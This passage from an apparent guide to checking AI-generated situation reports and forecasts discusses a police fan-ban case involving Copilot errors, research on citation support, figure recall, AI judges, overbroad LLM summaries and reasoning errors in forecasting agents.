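It isn't clear how many of these errors came from AI. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), drawing on confidential evidence, concludes that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query, but it doesn't identify them. Cooke attributes the slant of the police case to confirmation bias about the visiting supporters. Both explanations may well be right, since people are unlikely to question a chatbot that agrees with what they already believe. The same check catches an error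 from either origin. For the West Ham match, one look at a list of past fixtures would have been enough. The committee found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". In the Commons debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a committee member added that the force had not authorised the use of AI at the time.

The case also shows how one claim can appear to have several sources. One commander's letter of 10 October contained some of the inaccuracies, and another commander repeated them in the report of 24 October. An officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on that report. Senior officers also quoted the AI-generated information to the committee. Someone seeking confirmation could therefore have found several official documents and statements that all depended on the same mistakes.

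Some claims will never have a clear source. The officer who met the Dutch police by video on 1 October took notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. Nobody recorded the meeting, so the inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said. Keeping the copied passages from step 3 avoids this problem.

The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around any AI-assisted intelligence, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The report also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI and always have a person verify its output. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, and a misconduct investigation into the former chief constable and three others continues.

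### How often citations hold up

One bad report can't show how common such errors are. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) gives an estimate for a system that writes situation reports without human help. The researchers gave it 1,117 documents about 13 crises, including floods in Afghanistan and the war in Sudan. About 40% of the wider collection came from ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, and the rest from other relief sites and news outlets. The system sorts the text into topics and generates questions about each. It then retrieves relevant paragraphs, answers the questions with citations and summarises the answers.

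Annotators took ten answers from each crisis and checked all 983 claims in them, along with 1,146 citations. The cited passages fully supported 76.4% of the claims and partly supported another 5.9%. These add up to 82.3%, but the paper elsewhere gives a combined figure of 86.6%, so the lower total is safer to use. Every wholly unsupported claim had only one citation, but so did most claims overall.

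Answers averaged between seven and eight claims. If each claim had an independent 76.4% chance of being fully supported, only about 13% of answers would have full support for every claim. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, which would make that share higher, but a reviewer can still expect to find at least one claim that isn't fully supported in most answers of that length.

Not all of these problems are serious. Decostanzi and colleagues classified 4.3% of the citations as unnecessary. Another 4.5% were inferred, meaning the claim was implied in the sources but not stated. Some of those would pass as grounded under the definition used here. The dangerous ones are the 5.1% that were incorrect and the 3.0% attached to invented content, which together make up about one citation in twelve.

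The system's design may explain some of the incorrect citations. After the model has written an answer, a separate step tries to repair its citations by matching each claim to the most similar document. The similarity score is

$$s = 0.8 \times J + 0.2 \times \cos$$

where $J$ is the number of different words that the claim and the document share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. The second term compares the document with the original question and ignores the claim entirely. Suppose the claim is "union employer talks collapsed" and the source has "union employer talks adjourned". They share three of five different words, so $J$ is 0.6, although the one word that differs is the one that matters. A citation chosen this way shows that a document is about the same subject as the claim. The reviewer still has to find out whether it agrees.

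Five humanitarian experts mostly preferred the reports to those of two other systems, but did not rate any of the three particularly highly for reliability. Decostanzi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such systems can produce accurate and verifiable reports on their own. The reports do seem verifiable, because each citation leads to the original paragraph, but calling them accurate is generous when nearly a quarter of their claims lack full support.

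### Precision and recall of figures

Checking each claim in a text can't reveal what the text left out. For figures, a reviewer can measure both unsupported claims and omissions by comparing the text with a reference document. Let $M$ be the set of figures in the machine-written text and $R$ the set in the reference document.

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M|} \qquad\qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|R|}$$

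Precision is the share of the text's figures that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's figures that appear in the text. If an AI report has 20 figures, an official report has 50, and 5 appear in both, precision is 25% and recall is 10%.

The meaning of the numbers depends on the reference. Low precision against the source file suggests that figures came from somewhere else, but against an official report it may only mean that the report did not cover those subjects. A figure missing from the official report is unverified but could still be correct.

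*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) used these measures to study 121 professional and 261 machine-written situation reports on Cyclone Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, an earthquake in Puebla, Mexico, and floods in Kerala, India. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports, reading up to 400 of a day's Twitter posts for each one. A program then extracted the numbers, dropped dates and looked for exact matches in official reports from the same day. It also searched all the posts collected for that day to see which figures the models could have found there.

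| Event | Precision | Recall | Recall of casualty figures | Machine figures found in the posts | Official figures found in the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai | 14.9% | 11.0% | 33.0% | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| Hurricane Irma | 16.3% | 5.4% | 52.1% | 90.1% | 14.3% |
| Hurricane Maria | 15.3% | 8.9% | 12.5% | 85.8% | 19.6% |

The models seem to have invented few figures. Most of the numbers they wrote were in the posts, and 24 of the 25 matches Kumar checked by hand were genuine. But the reports reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the official figures. The share was higher for deaths, injuries and missing people, presumably because people post about those most, but for Hurricane Maria the difference was small.

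Exact matching misses pairs such as "about 2,000" and "1,987", and it counts an unrelated 12 in each document as a match. Such false matches were very common for the official figures. Of the 25 that the program found in the posts, only 4 referred to the same thing. Kumar didn't check the matches between machine and official reports in this way, so the recall figures may also be somewhat too high.

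### Reports that look complete

The machine reports did far better when Kumar asked only whether they covered the right subjects. To find out what those subjects are, Kumar had a DeepSeek model label the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai. A program grouped the labels, and Kumar reviewed the 25 most widespread groups and approved a final list of 15 "slots":

- the report's date, issuing body and other details
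- sources and attribution
- casualties and people affected
- displacement and the sites where displaced people are staying
- health, disease and nutrition
- physical, economic and agricultural damage
- funding
- education
- water, sanitation and hygiene
- food
- access constraints
- coordination
- needs and gaps in each sector
- response actions in each sector
- shelter and household items

An AI judge scores each slot 1 if the information is present, 0.5 if it is partly present and 0 if it is absent. The completeness score is the average over the slots where the judge gave a usable answer. No slot covers whether a report marks unconfirmed figures as unconfirmed, so a report could leave out every such caution without lowering its completeness score.

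The best machine reports on Cyclone Idai averaged 0.827 and the professional ones 0.821 when Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash judged them. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.852), and the professional reports scored higher with each of the three other judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, gave the machine reports 0.819 and the professional ones 0.845.

Even a tie overstates how well the machine reports did here. The prompt for the best machine reports included the names and definitions of the 15 slots, so the model had the marking scheme. The judges also read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off 30 of the 56 professional reports on Idai. When Kumar had Gemini read 12 long reports from the three main disasters in full, their average score rose by 0.056. A similar rise for the 30 long Idai reports would lift the professional average by about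 0.03, five times the machines' nominal lead. However, Kumar built the list of slots from those same Idai reports, which may favour the professionals.

Under every judge and for every disaster, the machine reports scored lower than the professional reports on the first slot, which covers a report's own date, issuing body, report number and authority. The gap ranged from 0.20 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a date, a reviewer can't tell whether a figure is outdated. Other gaps were less consistent. With Luna as judge, machine reports covered displacement much less well than professional ones for Idai, but slightly better for Irma.

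The headings in a situation report are therefore a poor guide to whether it is ready to use. Kumar advises treating such a draft as an unverified signal, getting the figures again from official channels, and letting the issuing office supply the date and authority. Reviewers should also check drafts for personal data, because some contained phone numbers and email addresses copied from the posts.

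### What a better model cannot recover

Kumar's central point is that most of the official figures were never in the input. A model given only the posts can't report how many tonnes of food an agency delivered if nobody posted the number. Even a better model would have to leave the number out or make it up.

In the table, 14.3% to 19.6% of the official figures appear in the posts, but the hand check suggests that most of those matches were coincidences. In the same check, 5 of 50 figures that the program had marked as absent turned out to be in the posts. Correcting for both kinds of error gives roughly 11% for each disaster. This is a rough estimate from small samples, but it is close to the share that the reports reproduced, so a better model might have found few more.

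Results for the other two disasters fit this explanation. The posts contained more of the official figures for Puebla and Kerala (36.2% and 39.0% before any correction), and the machine reports reproduced more of them (about 21% and 22%). This support is weak because Kumar had only eight pairs of reports for each disaster.

The rule has one exception. These disasters happened between 2017 and 2019, so a recent model's training data may include the official reports. The model could then output a figure from those reports that doesn't appear in the posts. That figure would be ungrounded even if it were correct, and the training data would contain no official reports on a new emergency.

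The limit applies to Kumar's sample of about 77,000 English-language posts, selected from some 24 million. Social media as a whole contained more than the models were given. All the machine reports also came from one family of models. Neither limitation affects the basic logic, but systems with other inputs could have very different recall.

Decostanzi and colleagues gave their system better input, professional reports and news articles that contained many of the facts that belong in a situation report, and it received a much more favourable evaluation. Their result doesn't conflict with Kumar's. They measured whether the cited passages supported what the system wrote, and the machine reports in Kumar's study also did well when he compared their figures with the posts. Decostanzi and colleagues didn't report recall against the official record, which is a different measure. Before checking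 any individual claim, a reviewer should find out what sources the system used and whether they could have contained the answer.

### Automatic scores and AI judges

Automatic scores are faster than checking hundreds of claims by hand. Kumar compared three of them with the completeness score on the three main disasters. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's word sequence reappears in the new text, had no significant relation to completeness. BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations to compare the words of the two texts by meaning. It was significantly lower for more complete reports, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.47. Length explains part of this for Idai, where longer reports were more complete but scored lower on BERTScore. With length held constant, the correlation was still −0.25.

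The third method was to ask Gemini to rate each report's usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility from 1 to 10. The ratings rose with completeness for Idai and fell with it for Irma and Maria, but none of the three correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. A high rating is therefore not evidence that a report is complete, let alone accurate. LT4CPR, a 2026 competition for automatic situation reports, nevertheless ranks its entrants by the average of two automatic measures, BERTScore and BLEURT. Kumar didn't test BLEURT.

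An AI judge with a narrow question does better. Kumar labelled 100 slots from Idai reports as present, partial or absent without seeing the judges' answers, then compared them. Raw agreement can mislead here, because two people who both say "present" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

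| Judge | Raw agreement with Kumar | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.790 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.828 | 0.617 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.856 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.910 | 0.799 |

Kumar's plan required agreement of at least 0.7 without specifying which measure. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but a judge that gave every item the same label could also have passed, because Kumar had given 72 of the 100 items one label. Its kappa would have been 0. Only Gemini passed on kappa. Luna, which supplied the main check on the other disasters, had a kappa of 0.762 on professional reports but only 0.470 on machine-written ones, which are the reports a reviewer would want it to check.

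These results are based on one disaster and one annotator, who had also approved the list of slots. Independent relief workers might agree with Gemini less. The results for figures in the previous sections don't depend on any AI judge, so they are more reliable.

Results from Decostanzi and colleagues' system also give reason for caution about AI judges. Annotators found 86.3% of the system's answers relevant to the question. An AI judge of relevance agreed with people 70.1% of the time, which the paper describes as high. If the judge rated the same answers, it would have agreed with people more often by marking every answer relevant.

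### Plausible claims and grounded claims

Sometimes no source is available to check a claim, such as a post published an hour after an earthquake saying that a bridge has collapsed. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) suggests sorting such claims by plausibility. Gemma 2, a small Google model, reads each post alongside the US Geological Survey's estimates of shaking, deaths and economic losses. It rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and gives a confidence score for that rating from 0 to 100. The system averages three ratings and can write separate reports from different groups of posts.

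The sorting could help a team decide what to verify first. The team might call someone nearby to check a plausible claim with a low confidence score, or an implausible claim from a place where the estimates are coarse. Douglas and colleagues cite the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, which brought down a high-rise in Bangkok but caused little structural damage elsewhere in the city. Regional estimates would have made a true report of the collapse look implausible.

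Douglas and colleagues' experiments on six earthquakes don't show that the ratings are reliable. They tested whether the scores varied between posts and whether the resulting reports differed, but random scores would vary too. They did not assess factual accuracy. Many of the confidence scores were also 100, which they attribute to the known tendency of language models to overstate their certainty.

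Plausibility is also least useful for catching the AI errors that readers are most likely to miss. A match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, for example, sounds plausible whether or not it took place. A reviewer can use plausibility to decide which claims to check first, but should never label a claim "supported" because it is plausible.

### The port-strike brief

The first three sentences of the brief contain five claims that a reviewer can compare with the file.

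| Claim | What the file contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dockers began a warning strike | A count of ten "earlier" warning strikes, which implies a current one | Supported by implication |
| The strike is to last 48 hours | Nothing | Not found |
| Three outlets carry the story | Three outlets reprint one news agency's story | Supported, but one source |
| Talks have collapsed | The two sides adjourned the talks | Contradicted |
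| The union president says the next stage will be total | The president promised this, then added that members will meet to decide | Supported, but incomplete |

Adjourning normally means that the two sides expect to meet again, though a cautious reviewer might label the fourth claim "not found" because talks can adjourn and then fail. Under either label, "collapsed" is unsupported and has to be removed.

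Excluding the date and the 85%, which is the system's own estimate, the brief has two figures: 48 hours and three outlets. The file has four: three outlets, ten earlier warning strikes, three that led to an indefinite strike, and 40% of grain exports. Only "three outlets" appears in both, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/4. A program that matched bare numbers would also pair the three outlets with the three strikes and put recall at 2/4, the kind of coincidence that Kumar found. The brief omits the figures a reader would need to question its forecast, and the one it got right makes a single story look like three.

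The reviewer can now rewrite the opening:

> Dockers have begun a warning strike (length to be confirmed). One news agency reports that the two sides have adjourned their talks, and three outlets reprint its story. The union president says that the next stage will be total and that members will meet to decide.

The brief still needs a date and the name of the office that issued it. The reviewer shouldn't guess either, and should ask whoever ran the system when it last searched for news, because the talks may have resumed after that.

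## Checking whether conclusions go beyond the evidence

The source file supports every fact in the corrected opening of the port-strike brief, though the length of the strike is missing. The forecast that follows could still go beyond the evidence. The union president promised that the next stage would be total, but the claim that "the union will call an indefinite strike" appears nowhere in the file. The reviewer has to judge whether the facts justify that inference.

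### A four-step check

1. Write out the premises, meaning the facts that the conclusion depends on. Keep any conditions that the source attached to them.
2. State the assumption that would have to be true for the premises to lead to the conclusion. Writers usually leave it out.
3. Ask what else would produce the same evidence.
4. Find the strongest conclusion that survives.

Suppose an AI system writes that a dock strike has pushed up the price of grain. Its evidence is that the strike began on Monday and the price had risen 4% by Friday. The unstated assumption is that nothing else moved the price that week. A bad harvest forecast or a weaker currency could have caused the same rise, so the reviewer could look at prices for buyers who don't use the port. If those rose just as much, the strike is probably not the main cause. Without such a comparison, the evidence supports only the conclusion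 that the price rose 4% in the week the strike began.

Step 4 is to find the strongest conclusion the evidence supports, because weakening a claim too far makes it uninformative, like the forecasts with "could" in the wording check. It is usually better to narrow the claim to fewer places or a shorter period, or to restore a condition.

The table applies step 2 to five common kinds of excess. The examples are again invented variations on the port strike.

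| Kind of excess | Evidence | Conclusion that goes too far | Unstated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | Dockers at one port have walked out | The country's dockers are on strike | Dockers at the other ports have joined |
| Cause read from correlation | Grain prices rose after the strike began | The strike raised grain prices | Nothing else moved prices |
| Stated plan read as a commitment | The union president promises a total stoppage | The union will stop all work | The president isn't saying this to gain leverage |
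| Dropped condition | The union will strike if employers cut pay | The union will strike | Employers will cut pay |
| Outdated base rate | Three of ten warning strikes led to an indefinite one, all before a law made ballots compulsory | The chance this time is 30% | The new law makes no difference |

### Wider scope

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models broaden a conclusion when they summarise it. They gave four older models 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them from general science journals and half from medical ones, and gave six newer models only the medical half. Some models also summarised 100 full medical articles, and the total came to 4,900 summaries. They classed a text as broad if its conclusions included at least one of these:

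- a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a number or a word such as "many" ("parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding about one sample to people in general
- a recommendation to act

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts were broad by this definition. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of these abstracts were broad, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

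| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. An organisation that adds "be accurate" to its prompt can't assume this solves the problem. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chat websites don't offer that setting.

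In one summary, Llama 3.3 described the diabetes drug dulaglutide as an effective and safe option for improving blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that two specific weekly doses had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary left out the doses, the period and the comparison, and added the claim that the drug was safe. A reviewer who checked only whether the trial had found a benefit would have accepted the summary.

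Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because odds grow much faster than frequencies. For example, the odds for Llama 3.3's summaries of abstracts were 39 times those for the originals, but the share with broad conclusions rose from 20% to 89%, about four and a half times.

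These figures count changes in breadth, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" was enough to make a summary count as broad, so many of the broader summaries may be harmless. Their finding that Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals is also less solid than it sounds. With the plain request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 40 broad summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41, but only ChatGPT-4.5's result met the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.047, compared with p = 0.064 for Claude).

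Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company. However, Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of them in March 2025, so the percentages don't describe today's systems. In the follow-up *Generics in science communication* (2025), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked laypeople, scientists and language models to rate scientific conclusions, including generics. The models gave higher ratings than either group of people. The researchers suggest that models may overuse generics because they overestimate how credible such statements are. This is plausible, but the study measured how models rate conclusions, which may differ from how they summarise them.

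Situation reports can claim more than their sources support. "Three clinics ran short of insulin on Monday" can become "Clinics are short of insulin", which a relief planner might take to mean the whole region. To catch this, the reviewer can put the source's sentence beside the report's and compare the subject, verb, tense and any numbers.

### Cause read from correlation

Changing a verb can make a correlation read as a causal claim. In one abstract that Peters and Chin-Yee used, about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional modifiable factor at its best level "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause seems more serious. Women with healthier habits may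 also have higher incomes or see doctors more often, and either could explain some of the difference in risk.

*SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of experiments, has an error category called "False Certainty" for answers that present a correlational or uncertain outcome as definite fact.

In crisis reporting, the evidence for a cause is often just a sequence of events, such as a rise in cholera cases after aid convoys stopped. The reviewer should ask what would probably have happened to cases if the convoys had continued, and could compare a nearby district where they did. If cases rose there too, the report should state the two events without linking them with "because".

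### An audit of poor forecasts

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty inferences in forecasts. Their benchmark, Bench to the Future 2, uses pastcasting, which means testing a forecaster on events already decided while showing it only documents from before the outcome. It has 1,417 yes-or-no questions written in October 2025 and resolved that December, many of them about regulation, government policy, markets or diplomacy. Each question comes with about 10,000 saved web pages, which an agent (a model that can search and read for itself) uses instead of the live web. A research trace records the agent's searches, the pages it opens and the notes it makes.

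The audit examined an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the study's four single-model agents. A sensible forecast can score badly, and an expert who knows the outcome may feel it was obvious all along. To limit this hindsight bias, Liptay and colleagues built a stronger forecaster for comparison. If the stronger forecaster had identified the decisive consideration before the outcome, the agent could reasonably have done so too. They selected 130 of the agent's forecasts, made up of roughly the worst 5% by score and the worst 5% relative to the stronger forecaster.

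Expert human forecasters found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts that had scored badly. Liptay and colleagues counted a case only if the agent repeated the error when rerun. The other 106 had scored badly without an error that met this standard, so a bad outcome is fairly weak evidence of bad reasoning.

The errors were of five types:

- judging a mild version of an event by the evidence against its most extreme version
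- following a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted the process behind it
- producing a good analysis and then falling back on a more conservative number (as FutureSearch notes, the analysis is sometimes better than the conclusion)
- misjudging whether political or business leaders would do what they had said
- missing the main incentive that a leader faced

The 24 cases don't give an error rate for the agent, because the experts did not examine its more successful forecasts. Liptay and colleagues expect that some of those were right for the wrong reason. The comparison reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it, because the stronger forecaster will have done much better on some questions by luck. All five authors work for FutureSearch, which sells access to the stronger forecaster and so benefits from showing faults that its own product avoids. The cases are still useful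 because readers can check the reasoning in them.

### A threat read as a decision

On 13 October 2025 Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities began a two-week warning strike. One benchmark question was whether the union would start a new nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December. The agent put the probability at 72% in its first run and 75% in its second. The stronger forecaster put it at 30%. No such strike took place. The union suspended its warning strike on 22 October and gave the government a month, and in December the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise.

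The agent relied mainly on the union's announced sequence of an ultimatum, a warning strike and then an indefinite strike. It also quoted the union's president, Chris Piwuna, who had said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". But a union leader who hoped to settle would probably have said the same thing, because a credible threat of a long strike puts pressure on the government. The quotation is therefore weak evidence that the union would strike.

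At the same press conference, Piwuna said that the union would meet after the two weeks to "decide when to begin an indefinite and comprehensive strike action". Liptay and colleagues call this an explicit hedge, but it is weaker than they suggest because Piwuna said "when", not "whether". The agent also recorded a clearer condition in its notes, that the union would escalate if the government failed to address its demands in the meantime. In the final rationale, the agent repeated the threat but left out that condition and the fact that the union had yet to decide when to strike. It mentioned a meeting of the union's executive council, but only as evidence for escalation.

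The agent also noted progress in the talks but gave it little weight. The stronger forecaster treated progress on five of the seven demands as a major reason to expect no strike. It also noticed that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that universities close for Christmas. A four-week ultimatum from Nigeria's national labour federation gave the union another way to wait without losing face.

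The same agent took other statements too literally, according to FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word*. In October 2025 President Trump cut off diplomatic contact with Venezuela. The agent gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year, even though it had noted Trump's history of abrupt reversals. In November Trump phoned Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and both men confirmed the call.

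Leaders often do what they say, so a reviewer can't discount every public statement. It helps to ask what the speaker gains by making the statement, what they would lose by backing down, and who actually makes the decision. If a union's members or council must approve a strike, the president's promise is evidence of what the president wants, but only indirect evidence of whether there will be a strike.

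### Evidence against a more extreme event

In October 2025 the agent gave a 15% chance that the United States would carry out a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. According to FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize*, its reasons included Venezuela's air defences, opposition in Congress and a shortage of troops for a full-scale invasion. The shortage of troops is a good argument against an invasion but has almost no bearing on a single drone strike. On 24 December a CIA drone hit an empty dock, which was enough to make the answer yes. FutureSearch accepts that the event was surprising, so 15% may not have been far wrong, even though the argument for it was faulty.

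Another case is harder to dismiss as hindsight. The agent gave a 7% chance that the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect an Iranian nuclear facility other than Bushehr in the last quarter of 2025. It based this on Iran's growing refusal to cooperate, but that refusal centred on the sites bombed that June, and inspectors had been visiting undamaged facilities since late August.

A scope error occurs when the evidence concerns only part of a category but the conclusion covers all of it. To check for one, the reviewer can write down the least dramatic event that would make the answer to the forecast question yes, then test whether each of the agent's arguments against a yes applies to that event. FutureSearch similarly advises users to spell out the range of outcomes they have in mind when they ask the question.

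A failed forecast can show more than one type of error. The agent gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct talks by the end of 2025, after the speaker of Lebanon's parliament had declared an American initiative "collapsed". FutureSearch uses the case in one article to illustrate taking a negotiating statement literally, and in another to illustrate picturing formal peace talks when a much smaller step would count. Both descriptions fit, and a reviewer who notices the error doesn't need to choose between them.

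### Base rates after conditions have changed

The Council of the European Union amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. In each of two runs, the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year. The next one came in March 2026. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* explains that the earlier amendments had been leading up to a mid-October deadline, and that September's comprehensive overhaul left little reason to act again so soon.

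The agent had found all of this. It wrote that the package might reduce the need for further action, but dismissed the possibility of a pause because it would contradict "established patterns". That argument is circular, since the question was whether the pattern would continue.

The agent made a similar mistake when forecasting turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million ballots would be cast, because no mayoral election had reached that number since 2001. But most of those elections had been uncompetitive. In 2025 an independent candidate was trying to mobilise voters excluded from the closed primaries, and primary turnout had already matched that of recent general elections. About 2.2 million people voted in the mayoral election.

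Before applying a base rate, a reviewer should ask what process produced the earlier cases and whether it still operates. This takes some discipline, because a writer can find something new in almost any situation and use it to dismiss a record that doesn't support their conclusion. A change is a good reason to depart from the base rate if it affects the process behind the earlier cases. The passing of the sanctions deadline affected that process, though appointing a new official with the same instructions probably would not have.

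### A motive the agent did not look for

Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a bill to create a national circular economy policy, which promotes reuse and recycling, but had never held the vote. One question in the benchmark was whether the house would approve the bill between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The agent put the probability at 30%, and the stronger forecaster put it at 70%. The house approved the bill on 29 October, 12 days before COP30, the UN climate summit, opened in Brazil.

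The agent treated the missed votes as evidence that the bill was stuck. It did not look for reasons the government might want the bill passed now. The stronger forecaster identified the COP30 summit as a powerful reason, since the host country would want environmental legislation to show its guests. In the agent's first run, neither its rationale nor any of its 17 searches mentioned COP30 or the climate.

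The missing search does not fully explain the low forecast. In its second run, the agent found information about COP30 through a broader query but kept relying on the record of missed votes and still gave only 35%. A reviewer therefore needs to check both whether the agent found relevant information and how it used that information.

In its rationale, the agent also cited industry's complaint that the current text was a "legislative monster". According to the agent's notes in the trace, industry supported the original bill and objected to a much longer text into which the house had merged it. The government, the opposition and industry had since agreed to separate the two. The agent mentioned this agreement in its rationale but left out industry's support for the original bill, which made opposition to the bill look broader than it was.

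FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* suggests asking an AI system to list what each person or group is trying to achieve, so that the user can add anything it has missed. This is sensible, but it is easy to think of a motive once the outcome is known. For instance, the article explains a late announcement of American road-safety grants by saying that officials wanted to save them up for one big announcement. If the grants had never appeared, someone could just as easily have said that officials wanted to cut spending. A proposed motive is more convincing if the reviewer can point to evidence for it from before the outcome. Such evidence existed for a bill in Brazil, which a group of pro-environment legislators had already listed among those the country should pass before a summit.

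### Reading the research trace

In both the Nigerian and the Brazilian case, the reviewer would need the research trace as well as the rationale. In the Nigerian case, the agent quoted Piwuna accurately, so a reviewer who only checked the rationale against its sources would have marked the quotation as supported. The lost condition appears in the agent's notes. In the Brazilian case, the rationale gives a careful account of parliamentary procedure but doesn't show that the agent searched for little else.

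The Nigerian trace has a further weakness that Liptay and colleagues don't discuss. In its rationale, the agent wrote that the union's record "strongly favors escalation" and gave one example, from 2022. All ten of its searches were about the autumn 2025 dispute, and its notes contain no count of earlier warning strikes. Some of the pages it read may have mentioned the union's history, but the agent had not researched that history enough to justify "strongly".

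Traces can be long, so a reviewer with little time can start with the list of searches, which shows what subjects the agent never looked into. The reviewer can then check the final rationale against the agent's notes on the few facts that the argument most depends on, looking for conditions and counter-evidence that the rationale leaves out. Dates are also worth checking. The agent gave more weight to the Brazilian complaint of 11 September than to the later agreement of 24 September.

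A trace shows what an agent read and wrote, but it can't prove which parts determined the probability. A reviewer without a trace can still run a few searches for the considerations most likely to be missing, such as an approaching deadline or a condition attached to a quotation. An organisation that regularly commissions reports should ask for traces from the start, since a supplier may not keep them.

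### Errors in newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on FABench, a benchmark of 287 questions set on 1 July 2026. The search tools return only material that the system classifies as public before then. On 76 of the questions, the models did worse on average than a forecaster who always answers 50%, with or without search. Wang and colleagues also traced eight questions in an earlier run and described three types of error.

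The first was to give an unofficial report more weight than a newer official statement. The question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. When the models could search only an archive of news and Wikipedia pages, none gave a probability above 40%. With filtered web search instead, four of them raised their forecasts to between 50% and 75%. Two of these cited a launch window from social media, although the head of the programme had more recently said the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. The launch did not happen by the deadline. Wang and colleagues think the models responded to how specific the report was and gave too little weight to its source and date.

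Another error was to follow a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. The models gave a 72% to 99% probability that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. This is a doubtful example of bad reasoning, since following a broad consensus is usually sensible and a 72% forecast leaves a 28% chance of being wrong. The probabilities near 99% are harder to justify, because a few forecasts were more pessimistic than the rest. In the traces that Wang and colleagues examined, the models that found those forecasts treated them as unlikely extremes.

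The models also applied correct evidence to the wrong case. When asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September, they found that a gold coin would take months to produce and applied that timetable to every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin that the Mint released sooner. A reviewer who confirmed the gold coin's timetable would still have missed the error unless they also checked whether the question was about that coin.

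The eight traced questions are examples of these errors and don't show how often they occur. Wang and colleagues chose them from questions the models had handled badly, and had no stronger forecaster to compare the models with as a check on hindsight. In other cases, the models recognised that a pattern had broken. Without search, they gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July 2026, as it had done repeatedly. After finding the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and reports of rising inflation, every model lowered that probability to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate. This example shows that newer models can abandon an outdated base rate when the evidence is clear and public, but not how reliably they do so.

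### The port-strike brief

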